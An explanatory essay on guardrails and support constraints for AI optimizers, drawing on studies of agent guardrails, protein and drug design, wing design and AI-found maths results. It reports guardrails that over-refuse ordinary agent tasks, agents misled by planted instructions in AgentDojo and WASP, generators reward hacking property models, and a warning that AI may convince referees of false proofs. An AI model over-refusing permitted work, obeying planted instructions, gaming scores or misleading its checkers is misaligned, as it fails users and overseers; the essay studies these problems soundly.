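This test builds in a conflict between safety and reward by defining harm as a high reward. Bengio and colleagues chose this to imitate cases where something the user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Even a perfect guardrail has to give up some reward here, so only the gap between the cheating guardrail and the others can count as overcaution. The trade-off could be milder elsewhere, since a better drug, for example, isn't necessarily more dangerous. In another respect the test is too easy, because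 the true theory is always on the list and each pull provides information about other arms with the same features, so no arm is truly unfamiliar.

### Averaging the theories instead

Later proposals for a "Scientist AI", a system meant to predict without pursuing goals, average over theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for estimating the expected probability of harm across all plausible explanations, so that an explanation that predicts harm can still block an action if it has enough weight. An epidemic theory with a millionth of the total probability would add only about a millionth to the estimated risk of the new drug. Averaging allows far more novelty, but it no longer guarantees protection when the correct theory has little weight.

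*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares the averaged risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds of harm, ln[p/(1 − p)], by a set amount. This avoids blocking an answer because of harm that would happen anyway, but it can be very strict about small risks. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.8. A limit of 1 would block the first answer and allow the second, unless the developers ignored differences between probabilities that small.

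The design also assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that cases where abstaining is itself risky need separate analysis. Withholding an effective treatment from dying patients would be such a case.

### How much overcaution is unavoidable

Some overcaution is unavoidable because a guardrail can't always distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum amount in *G-CARB*. Suppose a set of actions all look identical to the guardrail, a share p of them is harmful, and the guardrail allows each with probability q. The expected harm is then p × q. To keep it to at most r, q must be at most r/p, so the guardrail must block at least a fraction 1 − r/p of the harmless actions.

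A guardrail with no relevant data often cannot distinguish harmful new actions from harmless ones, so the share of harmless actions it must block depends heavily on how often new actions are harmful. If the permitted risk is 1% and 10% of the actions are harmful, the guardrail must block at least 90% of the harmless ones. If 2% are harmful, it must block half, and if fewer than 1% are harmful, it need not block any.

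The researchers also measured overcaution on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs an ordinary task while the data it reads may contain malicious instructions. They replayed 984 recorded episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and determined where a gate would have stopped the agent. Without a gate, harm occurred in 13.3% of episodes with one model and 22.5% with the other. At strict risk limits, the gates would have stopped almost every episode.

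At risk limits of 5% and 10%, the agents completed more tasks when the gate checked only the parts of the history connected to the proposed action, but checking a random selection of the same size helped about as much. The gate's formula added risk points for private data or malicious text anywhere in the history it checked, even if the proposed action didn't involve them. So at least some of the excess caution came from a crude risk score rather than from unavoidable ignorance.

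### Predictive guardrails on language-model agents

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models as world models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Before an agent acted, a second copy of the same model predicted the consequences. In one setting the agent could ask for this prediction as advice, and in another the prediction could block the action and make the agent revise it. The tests covered office-style digital work (HarnessAudit) and simulated household tasks (IS-Bench). The table compares agents without predictions to agents whose actions could be blocked.

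| Model | Digital work: safety score | Digital work: completion score | Household tasks completed | Household tasks confirmed completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 77.6% → 77.6% | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 96.2% → 92.6% | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 98.7% → 94.2% | 28.3% → 21.2% |
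| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 97.5% → 94.0% | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four models safer at digital work, but three of them completed less of it. Only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. The checks also multiplied the tokens processed per task by 6.3 for digital work and 3.2 for household tasks. Advice alone lowered the digital safety score of two models.

An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score alone doesn't show that its guardrail has good judgment. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues reversed the guardrail's predictions, so that it tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the correct predictions, while its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

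The explanation for a rejection also matters. When the researchers kept the guardrail's verdicts but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. A useful explanation can help an agent find another way to reach the same goal, which reduces the loss from blocking the first one.

### Why SafePred improved both

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a similar guardrail. The agent, GPT-4o, operated a computer while a second model, Qwen3-Max, predicted the short-term and long-term consequences of each action. With the guardrail, the agent followed the safety rules in 99% of tasks on the OS-Harm benchmark, up from 87%, and completed 35% of them, up from 22%. On WASP, a set of web tasks containing malicious instructions, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%.

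Malicious instructions are probably the main reason for the difference. They can make an agent break a safety rule and abandon its task at the same time, so resisting them improves both scores. The OS-Harm results fit this explanation. The number of completed tasks rose from 12 to 24 among the 56 with short-term risks, which include the attacks. Among the 44 with long-term risks, such as insecure code, it rose only from 10 to 11. (The paper gives 35% for the long-term group, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks, and the other published counts imply 25%.)

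Besides blocking harmful actions, SafePred penalises actions that don't help with the task, suggests alternatives and prompts the agent to revise its plan. In one case it got the agent out of a repetitive loop. Some of the improvement therefore came from better planning, and a weak agent with a more capable adviser had plenty of room to improve. By contrast, most of the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested already completed more than 80% of their work, and their adviser was usually a copy of themselves.

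Chen and colleagues found that other versions were clearly too cautious. A general safety prompt, without SafePred, raised compliance on the long-term tasks from 93% to 100% but cut the number completed from 10 to 1. When they used weaker models as SafePred's predictor, overall completion on OS-Harm was between 19% and 24%, about the same as without a guardrail. They report that open models without special training often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk, a mistake that could also affect novel solutions.

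Even a low rate of false alarms can block long plans. On recorded WASP episodes, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. If these errors were independent, 60% of safe 20-step plans would trigger at least one false alarm. The agent can often revise a blocked step, but a novel plan may depend on a step that has no substitute.

### A test for lost novelty

None of these experiments measures the loss of novel solutions. The language-model benchmarks score agents on predefined tasks that don't require novel solutions, and the replayed AgentDojo episodes contain only what the agents had already done. The bandit experiment measures lost reward, but every arm combines features that the theories already describe. The results therefore show that guardrails can reduce performance on routine tasks, but not whether they reduce it more on tasks that require novel solutions.

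A modified bandit could measure this. Some arms would have an eleventh feature that never appears in the guardrail's earlier data. This feature would usually add harmless reward, but in a known share of these arms it would cause an explosion. Explosions would no longer depend on high rewards, so the best arm could be safe. Other arms would have the same rewards and risks but only familiar features.

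For each group, the researchers would measure how much reward the agent loses compared with one that has the cheating guardrail. The extra cost of novelty would be

(reward lost on unfamiliar arms) − (reward lost on familiar arms),

with both groups held to the same rate of explosions. A third group of arms, with familiar features in new combinations, would show whether the guardrail also blocks recombination.

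The formula from Yu and colleagues would show how much of the loss was avoidable. If 5% of the unfamiliar arms explode and the permitted risk is 1%, a guardrail that can't tell which arms will explode has to reject at least 80% of the harmless ones. Rejecting 95% of them would be more cautious than the limit requires, even for that guardrail. If a guardrail rejects only 40% and stays within the limit, it must be able to distinguish some harmful arms from harmless ones, even though it has no data on the new feature.

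## Tests on proteins, drug molecules and wings

Protein engineers have run a similar test on real molecules. They used models to generate designs at increasing distances from the training data, well past where anyone would trust the predictions, and then made the proteins to see which worked.

### From two mutations to fifty

GB1, a fragment of a bacterial protein, is 56 amino acids long and binds to the antibody IgG. A mutation replaces one amino acid with another. An earlier experiment had measured the binding of about 536,000 variants, nearly all those possible with one or two mutations. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) trained models on these measurements and used them to design variants with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations.

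The simplest model was linear, so it gave each mutation a fixed effect and added up the effects. A fully connected neural network could also learn how mutations affect each other. Convolutional networks learned patterns that recur along the protein, and a graph network did the same using the protein's three-dimensional structure.

The researchers also trained 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting values. Their predictions agreed closely for variants with one or two mutations, but diverged and became implausibly extreme for more distant variants. The researchers therefore made two more predictors by combining all 100 networks. One used the median prediction, and the other, more cautious one used the 5th percentile, a value that 95 of the 100 predictions exceed.

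There were 1,968 designs, 41 for each combination of the eight predictors and six distances. Yeast cells produced the designs for display on their surface, and fluorescent labels showed whether each design had reached the surface, which usually means it folded, and whether it bound IgG.

With 5 or 10 mutations, nearly all the designs from the linear and fully connected models bound more strongly than natural GB1, and the combined networks did about as well. The single convolutional networks and the graph network did worse, and few of their ten-mutation designs bound strongly. Beyond 10 mutations, most designs didn't bind at all. The most distant design that worked had 20 mutations and came from the cautious predictor, but it bound much more weakly than natural GB1.

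Fahlberg and colleagues then retested some designs one at a time. All five of the strong binders with 5 or 10 mutations again bound better than natural GB1, but all five of the chosen binders with 20 mutations bound worse.

They conclude that the models can extrapolate to between 2.5 and 5 times as many mutations as the training data contain (5 and 10 divided by 2). Nobody tested designs with 11 to 19 mutations, so the best models may extrapolate somewhat further than 5 times.

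### Why ten mutations worked and twenty mostly failed

The linear model's success suggests that the effects of these mutations mostly add up, as in the additive version of the ten-part design. If they do, measuring each mutation once or twice is enough to predict how a variant with ten of them will behave. The training data also include measurements of nearly every pair of mutations together. A ten-mutation design then recombines measured pieces, although nobody has measured the full combination.

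However, the data contain no groups of three mutations, and the number of such groups rises quickly as mutations are added. The last column assumes that one in 1,000 of these groups ruins binding in a way that single mutations and pairs don't reveal, and that the groups fail independently. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented.

| Mutations in the design | Pairs | Groups of three | Chance that no group of three ruins it |
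|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 89% |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 32% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | almost zero |

The hidden interactions are equally common at every distance, yet designs go from nearly always working to mostly failing between 10 and 20 mutations. A limit on the number of mutations can therefore be useful even though nothing special happens at any particular number. The right limit depends on how common the hidden interactions are, which can't be determined from data on pairs.

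### A misleading test of the models

Before making any designs, Fahlberg and colleagues tested the models on an existing set of variants with up to four mutations, all at four positions known to interact strongly. They used each model to search for the 100 best of 121,174 four-mutation variants. The graph network did best regardless of how many variants could be tested, and the linear model was clearly the worst at predicting the variants' ranking. In the design experiment, however, the linear model was among the best and the graph network among the worst.

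This is probably because the designers' search could choose which positions to mutate. With the linear model, the search kept to a few positions and to mutations that were beneficial individually, so it mostly avoided the interactions the model couldn't represent. This fits the result by Qian and colleagues that a model needs to be accurate only along the optimizer's path. Someone who used the four-position test to decide how far to trust each model would therefore have given the most freedom to the wrong one.

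The graph network was better at designing proteins that folded, though this wasn't the aim. Its designs often did so with as many as 50 mutations, but they didn't bind IgG. One with 40 mutations reached the yeast surface at more than twice the natural protein's level, and software predicted that it had an entirely new fold. In Fannjiang and Listgarten's categories, this would be a new structure, but without the function that made GB1 interesting.

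Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that the training data explain this. A mutation can stop GB1 from binding by damaging the binding site or by preventing the protein from folding. Folding failures are much more common because most of the protein's amino acids are needed for folding, so networks that capture general patterns learned mainly about folding. The linear and fully connected models focused on particular positions, and their distant designs tended to fail by not folding at all.

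### What a limit of two mutations would have cost

A rule that confined the search to the distance covered by the data would have allowed at most two mutations. The dataset already contained nearly every such variant, so the optimizer could have done little more than return the best one in it.

An earlier experiment on the same protein provides a more distant design to compare with that variant. In *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* (2021), Gelman, Fahlberg and colleagues searched for designs with the highest minimum score across four models, so a design did well only if every model rated it highly. Their ten-mutation design had a dissociation constant of 5 nanomolar (nM), the concentration of IgG at which half of the protein's binding sites are occupied. A lower number means tighter binding. Natural GB1's is well above 100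 nM, so fewer than 5% of its sites would be occupied at 5 nM.

The best one-mutation and two-mutation variants in the training data bound better than natural GB1 but much less well than the ten-mutation design. These variants bound too weakly for the assay to determine their binding constants, so the exact constraint loss is unknown. But this is a rare case where researchers know roughly what the best permitted solution is and have also made a better one outside the limit. The constraint loss is at least the difference between the two, because an even better variant may exist.

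Four of the mutations in the ten-mutation design ranked below 300th when the model scored them individually, yet the design's predicted score was more than twice that of a variant combining the ten highest-scoring single mutations.

The later study gives less reason to think that the designs bind more tightly. Fahlberg and colleagues measured binding at a range of IgG concentrations and found that their designs' dissociation constants did not differ significantly from that of natural GB1, although the maximum signal was larger. They suspect that their designs release IgG more slowly, and that the original measurements had favored slow release rather than tight binding. If so, the models successfully extrapolated a property that is not quite the one a protein engineer would want.

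Gelman and colleagues also made designs with 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. All four were insoluble when produced in bacteria, so the researchers could not test their binding. A cautious search with no limit on the number of mutations would have wasted effort, but a limit of two would have excluded the best design in the study.

### Distance is only part of it

The number of mutations in a protein variant is a misleading measure of how unfamiliar it is to a model, because some mutations are more unfamiliar than others. Gelman and colleagues tested models on five proteins. In one test, the new variants contained amino acid changes that were absent from the training data. Convolutional networks still predicted these variants very well for one protein (a correlation above 0.9) and moderately well for two others (above 0.6). In another test, the new variants had mutations at positions that never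 changed in the training data, and every model did far worse.

So a variant with ten familiar mutations can be safer than a variant with one mutation at an untested position, yet a limit of two mutations excludes the first and allows the second. A better rule for GB1 might allow about ten mutations but require that each one, and preferably each pair, appear in the data. This would limit the parts of a variant rather than the whole, as in the theorem by Kuba and colleagues.

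A distance that is safe for one protein may also be too long or too short for another. *Machine Learning*, a commentary on experiments by Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues, reports that the same approach was better at generating working variants of one green fluorescent protein than of two related ones from other species.

### Similarity limits for drug molecules

Drug molecules have no common template from which to count changes, so chemists usually define an applicability domain by similarity. A *fingerprint* lists the small structural features in a molecule, and the Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two molecules have 40 features each and share 30, their similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. A molecule is inside the domain if its similarity to at least one training molecule reaches a chosen threshold.

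A drug needs several properties at once, and researchers often predict each one with a separate model trained on different molecules. A support constraint then permits only molecules that fall within every model's domain. Strict thresholds may leave no such molecules, while loose ones may admit molecules for which the predictions are worthless.

Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, built a system called DyRAMO to choose the thresholds. They used it to design inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. The models predicted how strongly a molecule inhibits EGFR, how long it survives metabolism and how easily it crosses membranes. For each set of thresholds, a generator proposed molecules and received the reward

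(v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × v₃^w₃)^(1/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)) if the molecule was inside all three domains, and 0 otherwise.

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are scores for how desirable the predicted properties are, and the w's are weights. The reward multiplies these scores, so an excellent score for one property can't fully make up for a terrible score for another.

DyRAMO then scored each combination of thresholds by multiplying a measure of how strict it was by the average reward of the top 10% of the molecules. Each run tried 40 of the 512,000 possible combinations. In the main experiment, the search settled on similarity thresholds of 0.66 for inhibition, 0.55 for metabolic stability and 0.43 for permeability. The inhibition threshold was the highest partly because the researchers had set DyRAMO to prioritize that prediction.

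These thresholds mark the region supported by the training data, not one where the models' predictions have been validated. DyRAMO set them by balancing strictness against predicted reward, not by measuring how the models' errors grow as similarity falls. Yoshizawa and colleagues also warn of *activity cliffs*, where two very similar molecules have very different activities. An activity cliff can make a prediction badly wrong even inside the domain, as the sudden drop near the maximum dose does in the dosing example.

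### Gefitinib, and the molecules nobody made

With the thresholds in place, the generator produced molecules predicted to reach half-maximal inhibition at concentrations below 10 nM. They contained quinazoline, a double-ring structure found in many known EGFR inhibitors. Without the thresholds, the predicted properties were also good, but the molecules looked very different from known inhibitors and from the training data. The researchers regard this as reward hacking, meaning the generator exploited the models' errors.

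They also removed the approved EGFR drugs from the data for the property models and ran the search again. DyRAMO's new designs included gefitinib, one of the removed cancer drugs. In a harder test, they removed 777 molecules that linked the three datasets, which made the domains overlap less. DyRAMO still rediscovered some of the removed inhibitors, whose measured activity was fairly high.

This is good evidence that a similarity limit leaves room for valuable molecules that the property models have never seen, but weaker evidence about novelty. Gefitinib shares its quinazoline core with many of the drugs chemists developed around it, and related molecules probably remained in the data. The generator had also learned to write molecules from 224,153 examples in the public database ChEMBL, and those examples may have included gefitinib itself.

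Nobody made or tested the unconstrained molecules, so the case against them is also incomplete. They were unlike known inhibitors, but a radically new inhibitor would be too. Most probably wouldn't work, since the models had little basis for rating them highly. But the experiment can't show whether the limit excluded only failures or also a few valuable molecules. The new molecules inside the limit were untested too, so their high scores are only predictions.

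Limits from many models can accumulate. When Yoshizawa and colleagues went from three properties to 13, most of DyRAMO's thresholds had to be low. They attribute this to the problem's difficulty and suggest gathering new data or using physical simulations to get beyond the training molecules.

### The choice of domain

*Impact of Applicability Domains to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Langevin, Grebner and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 ways of defining the permitted region, or domain. The researchers, most of whom worked at the drug company Sanofi, judged each domain by whether it led to molecules that chemists would consider making, rather than by whether the model's predictions were reliable. As in DyRAMO, a molecule outside the domain scored zero.

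Fifteen Sanofi researchers looked at 100 molecules for one drug target, JAK2, without being told which ones came from a computer. Twenty of the molecules came from each of four domains, and chemists had made the other 20.

| Source of the molecules | Average share rejected |
|---|---|
| Similarity of more than 0.5 to a training molecule | 100% |
| Standard drug-likeness score within the range of the data | 100% |
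| Similarity limit plus ranges for physical properties | 90% |
| Ranges for physical properties and for counts of each structural feature | about the same as for real molecules |
| Real molecules from the dataset | about 15% |

DyRAMO uses the first kind of rule, although it ended up with a stricter threshold for inhibition, and its published examples had also passed two other filters. One weakness of such a rule is that an ordinary fingerprint records whether a feature is present but not how often, so a generator can repeat a feature many times without reducing the molecule's measured similarity to the data. Under another similarity rule, the optimizer exploited the limit as well as the model, generating molecules that weighed about 1,000 daltons on average, twice as much as those in the dataset.

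The rule that did best requires the count of each feature to lie within the range seen in the data. A feature that never appears in the data must therefore have a count of zero, so in effect the rule forbids new local structures and allows only new arrangements of old ones.

This rule nevertheless led to more varied molecules than the looser ones did. With a loose rule, the generator found a small region where the model gave very high scores and kept producing variations on the same flawed structure. The stricter rule excluded those structures, so the generator explored more of the region around the known molecules. It also came close to two patented molecules that were in neither the model's data nor the generator's. A tighter limit can thus lead an optimizer to more varied solutions, even though it allows a narrower range of them.

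The stronger optimizer needed tighter limits. Langevin and colleagues compared a neural network that writes molecules as text with two genetic algorithms, which change and combine existing molecules. Several domains worked adequately for the genetic algorithms but let the neural network produce poor molecules. With the best domain, however, the neural network reached much higher predicted scores than the genetic algorithms.

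The approach failed when the data were too varied. One dataset had 166 diverse molecules, of which only eight were active against the target. This resembles the early stage of a drug project, when chemists are looking for a first lead rather than improving one. The generator never found a molecule the model predicted to be active under the strict domains, and under the looser ones it found high-scoring molecules that were clearly unsuitable as drugs. None of the domains gave a satisfactory compromise.

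A dataset with two distinct families of molecules caused a related problem. Limits based on either family alone worked well, but ranges that covered both also allowed the gap between them, where there were no data. The best rule then produced molecules with poor drug-likeness scores.

The chemists' verdicts help catch absurd molecules, but chemists can also mark a molecule down for being novel. Langevin and colleagues give the example of ivermectin, a marketed drug derived from a natural product, whose very large ring would rule it out of many current drug programmes. The best domain limits ring size, so if all the molecules in a project's data had small rings, that domain would exclude a drug like ivermectin however well it worked.

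### Better values from familiar molecules

A limit on similarity restricts a molecule's structure but not how well it works, so the molecules within the limit may include one that is better than any in the data. Finding it requires a model that can predict that it is better, which some common models can't do. A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging values from its training data, so its predictions never exceed the highest value in that data.

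*Extrapolation is Not the Same as Interpolation* proposes training a model to predict the difference in activity between two drugs, rather than the activity of one. If the training drugs have activities from 4 to 7, an ordinary random forest can't predict more than 7 for a new drug. The differences between those drugs range from −3 to 3, so a forest trained on them can predict that a new drug's activity is 1 higher than that of the best known drug, or 8.

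The paper compared the two approaches on thousands of drug datasets and hundreds of gene-expression datasets, using three standard kinds of model. For all three, the pairwise approach was far better at identifying examples whose values exceeded any in the training set.

The result shows that some of what looks like constraint loss is selection loss, a failure to recognise good options within the limit. A better model can reduce selection loss without widening the permitted region. The result doesn't show that models can be trusted with unfamiliar molecules. In a test like this, the record-breaking examples come from the same datasets as the rest, so many of them may be structurally familiar.

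### Glider wings and a limit that excluded little

The most detailed count of what a support limit excludes comes from aircraft design. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2026) made 150,000 runs of Tornado, a program that calculates the airflow around a wing. They trained five neural networks on 73,000 of these runs and kept the rest for purposes such as calibration and testing. They then searched 16,384 wing shapes for ones that would perform well at three speeds.

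The support limit capped the average distance from a proposed wing, at a given speed and angle, to its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. The cap was set so that 95% of a separate sample from the same data would pass. A wing also had to meet conditions on lift, stability and the loads where it joins the aircraft. It had to meet these across the whole range of likely prediction errors, not just for the average prediction.

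Of the 16,384 wings, 2,998 met every condition. The researchers chose 20 of these and fixed their choice before running Tornado on each at all three speeds. All 60 runs stayed within the limits. The error ranges were right for all 14 quantities at once in 58 of the 60 runs. If the researchers hadn't calibrated the ranges on separate data, they would have been right in only 10.

In an appendix, removing the support limit raises the number of acceptable wings from 2,998 to 3,077, and the number that no other wing beats on every objective from 198 to 200. The limit had rejected 2,966 wings, but all but 79 of them also failed some other condition.

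The margins for prediction error excluded far more wings. If the rule had used average predictions alone, 9,409 wings would have passed, more than three times as many as did. The margins may have been wider than necessary, because lift in the 60 follow-up runs was always within 2.4% of its target, and the rule allowed 5%. Many of the rejected wings would probably have been acceptable, but the researchers simulated only wings that had passed.

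| Rule | Acceptable wings, according to the model |
|---|---|
| All conditions, with 95% error ranges | 2,998 |
| The same without the support limit | 3,077 |
| 90% error ranges | 5,736 |
| Average predictions only | 9,409 |

The support limit did little harm here, partly because all 16,384 wings in the search lay within the ranges used to generate the training data. The limit could therefore remove only wings in thinly covered corners of those ranges. The ranges themselves were a stronger constraint. They allowed a full wingspan of up to 20 metres, and the wing with the least drag had a span of 19.9 metres. Longer wings generally reduce this kind of drag, so a wing with even less drag probably lies just outside the range. The wing that best balanced the three objectives had a span of 15.2 metres, so the range may have limited that result much less.

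Nobody simulated the 79 extra wings, so the count depends on the model's predictions in the region where they are least reliable. Its average error was about 2.7 times as large on a set of unusual wings as on ordinary ones. Testing all 79 at three speeds would take 237 more runs of Tornado, which the researchers had already run 150,000 times. Those runs would show how closely the networks match Tornado, but not how the wings would fly, because Tornado ignores friction and assumes that the air flows smoothly over the wing.

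### Success rates and the best design missed

In these studies, moderate limits kept GB1 designs at distances where nearly all worked, and kept generated molecules at a standard chemists would accept. But a high success rate doesn't show that little was lost, because a designer often needs only one excellent result.

Suppose that 90% of the designs inside a limit work and are twice as good as the existing product. Outside it, only 5% work, but those are ten times as good. A laboratory that tested 41 designs from outside would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that worked. Staying inside the limit would give a much higher success rate, but the laboratory would usually miss its best result. This reasoning applies only where failed tests cost little and do no harm, as when testing a protein on a yeast cell.

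GB1 didn't follow this pattern. Even the most promising of the 328 designs with 20 mutations bound less well than natural GB1. With these models and data, raising a limit from 10 mutations to 20 would have gained nothing, while lowering it to two would have lost a great deal. More than 10⁴⁰ variants have exactly 20 mutations, so some may be far better than any variant with 10, but the models could not reliably find them.

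The GB1 experiment is the most informative of these tests because the researchers made designs on both sides of any plausible limit. The equivalent for drug molecules would be to synthesise a sample of the molecules that each domain excludes and measure their activity. Neither Yoshizawa and colleagues nor Langevin and colleagues did this, and it would be expensive, since most of the excluded molecules would probably be hard to make and useless.

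## The record of AI discoveries and what checked them

Laboratory tests can show how designs perform at a chosen distance from the data, but they seldom produce a result that people had long sought without success. Some AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026 were such results. For each, the relevant questions are how far the result was from what people already knew, whether anything constrained the search, and how people confirmed that the result was right.

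### A conjecture most experts believed

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, which is only slightly better because the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

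In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) traced most of the proof's parts to earlier work. Erdős's grid consists of numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new construction replaces these with an endless sequence of larger number systems. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences and had used them in coding theory and sphere packing. The new step was to keep the set of primes fixed and let the number system grow, whereas Erdős had kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes.

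Sawin explains that people could easily miss this because applying Erdős's method to any single larger system just gives Erdős's bound again. Someone who tried one system after another would have seen no progress and no sign that the choice of system matters. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but found the idea intimidating and made no headway.

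According to Thomas Bloom, a mathematician would have found the proof only by spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, thinking other number systems worth exploring, and knowing the relevant number theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition (an invented figure), independently of the others, one in 10,000 would meet all four. That is as rare as AlphaGo's move 37, so a quantilizer based on mathematicians' behaviour could take this approach reliably only if its guarantee were weakened by the same factor of 10,000. The weaker guarantee hardly matters in mathematics, because a failed proof only wastes some time.

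The search seems to have had few constraints. OpenAI tried a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, with no special training for mathematics and no scaffolding to guide it through proof strategies. The model's training would still have favoured ideas that its base model could produce. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, says it tried ideas from many areas of mathematics and spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. A rule that whole constructions must resemble published ones would have excluded the result, though nearly all of it would have been allowed if only the parts had to be familiar.

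### A counterexample anyone can check

The second result is much easier to verify. It concerns maps that send each point (x, y, z) to another point by three polynomial formulas, where the coordinates can be complex numbers. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone locally, because two points that are close enough together never land in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture held that such a map can also be undone globally, so no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are.

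In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that came out of work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. With u = 1 + xy, the map is

F(x, y, z) = ( u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),  y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but a few lines of arithmetic confirm that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0).

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture looks like an extraordinary coincidence. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, while a polynomial of its degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

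Mathematicians have since found a more natural explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, any one of which could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. But if the two factors share no root, a small change can't swap their roots, so locally the cubic still determines the pair (once a rule fixes how the two factors are scaled). The conjecture ruled out this behaviour. The difficult part is finding a three-dimensional slice of the problem that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfying explanation of why one exists. The formula is bizarre as a list of coefficients but fairly familiar as a fact about factoring, so how far it lies from what was already known depends on how one describes it, as is also true of pictures inside a neural network.

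### Why exact checking makes a support constraint unnecessary

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle. Others had posted checks in Lean, another proof checker, on the day of the announcement. Proof checkers test every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic so, unlike learned models, they are no less reliable when a proof is unfamiliar.

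This matters more as the search gets wider. Suppose a system produces a million candidate proofs, of which one is correct. A learned judge that wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000 would pass about 1,000 bad proofs along with the correct one, while an exact checker would pass only the correct one. A support constraint exists to stop an optimizer from exploiting errors in its score, and an exact checker's score has no such errors. The system can therefore search everywhere with no constraint loss, and the worst likely outcome is that it finds nothing.

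Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a measure of difficulty that helps show what exact checking makes possible. It is based on the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and a later one might be to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers thinks the whole list would be fairly short.

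Trying every possible k-bit hint amounts to best-of-n sampling from an expert, with n = 2^k. If the samples are selected by a flawed score, this could multiply the expert's rate of harm by as much as 2^k, which is about a billion for 30 bits of hints. With an exact checker, wrong hints only use up computation, because the checker rejects the proofs they produce.

People rather than a proof checker verified the original unit distance proof, and people are not exact checkers. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, says checking went fairly smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages, and that a longer one might have found fewer willing readers. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. A human referee is therefore more like a learned judge than Isabelle, and could well do worse on long and unfamiliar arguments.

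Even an exact checker certifies only the statement it is given. Ramos and colleagues had to make sure that their statement matched the conjecture, so they also proved that the entries in their matrix are the derivatives that define the Jacobian. No proof can show that a statement matches the physical world. A checker could certify that a glider wing meets every requirement according to the equations in Tornado, the airflow program described earlier, but Tornado ignores friction. A proof that a plan is safe is similarly a proof about the world model. It rules out errors in the reasoning from the model to the plan, but not errors in the model itself, so the validated region matters as much as before. A valid proof also doesn't certify anything else the system did while looking for it.

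### Counterexamples and proofs

Two results are too few to show how often AI makes discoveries like these. *About FrontierMath*, by the research group Epoch AI, calls results such as the unit distance proof an existence proof that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. These results leave other questions open, such as the significance of the problems AI can solve.

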